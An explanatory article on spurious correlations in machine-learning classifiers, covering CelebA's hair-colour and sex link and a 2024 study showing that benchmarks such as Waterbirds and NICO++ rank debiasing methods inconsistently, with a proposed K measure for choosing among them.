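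In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so models that learn to recognise blond hair tend to use sex as well. Researchers object to this because sex is a sensitive attribute and has nothing to do with the task, although Bell and Wang doubt that this link does much harm through stereotyping. The fact that a person wouldn't use a feature is a weak objection when people built the system to notice what they miss. By that standard, predicting sex from images of the retina would be spurious however well it worked.

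Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious mostly depends on what the developer or user intends or expects. This is right about which correlations a developer should want, but whether a pneumonia model works in Indiana is a matter of fact. Deciding whether it needs to work there takes judgement. Bell and Wang also note that researchers who demand that a correlation should generalise rarely say under which conditions. Without that detail, every correlation would count as spurious, because none holds under every imaginable condition.

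### Benchmarks that disagree

Researchers use benchmarks to compare the many methods for making models rely less on spurious correlations. One benchmark, Waterbirds, tests whether a model can tell waterbirds from landbirds regardless of the background. The usual score is the model's accuracy on its worst group, such as waterbirds on land. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the benchmarks often contradict each other. In results previously published by others, the best of 22 methods on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. The top method can also vary on a single benchmark, since a different one comes first on Waterbirds in the paper's own table.

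They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing to correct. Different methods should get different scores. And benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly. To judge how similar two benchmarks are, they calculate

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

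The reweighted model is the same network, trained with more weight on examples from small groups, such as waterbirds on land. This makes the misleading link less useful. If $K$ is high, the link accounts for much of the task's difficulty.

ImageNetBG, a benchmark about picture backgrounds, failed all three requirements. An ordinary model's accuracy on it varied between groups with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, failed the third requirement. Bell and colleagues don't blame its creators, who made it for another purpose.

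The values of $K$ also help explain the contradiction between Waterbirds and NICO++. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which means that reweighting helped on Waterbirds and hurt on NICO++. NICO++ is hard, and the best method scored only 37.8% on the worst group, but a misleading link is apparently not the main reason. A method could therefore be excellent at removing such links and still do badly on NICO++.

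Bell and colleagues suggest that developers calculate $K$ for their own data and use the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. In their trials, this came first or tied for first on five of eight datasets, compared with choosing by average score. Its advantage over the next best choice was never much more than one percentage point, and on one dataset it did several points worse. Like the audits of recorded attributes, the approach works only if someone has already identified and recorded the misleading feature.

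One of the eight datasets was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Image models tend to do worse on homes outside the West. A spurious correlation between objects and their surroundings is probably not the main cause, because $K$ was low and the recommended method raised accuracy in the worst region only from 58.7% to 59.3%. The objects in those homes may look different from those in the training data.
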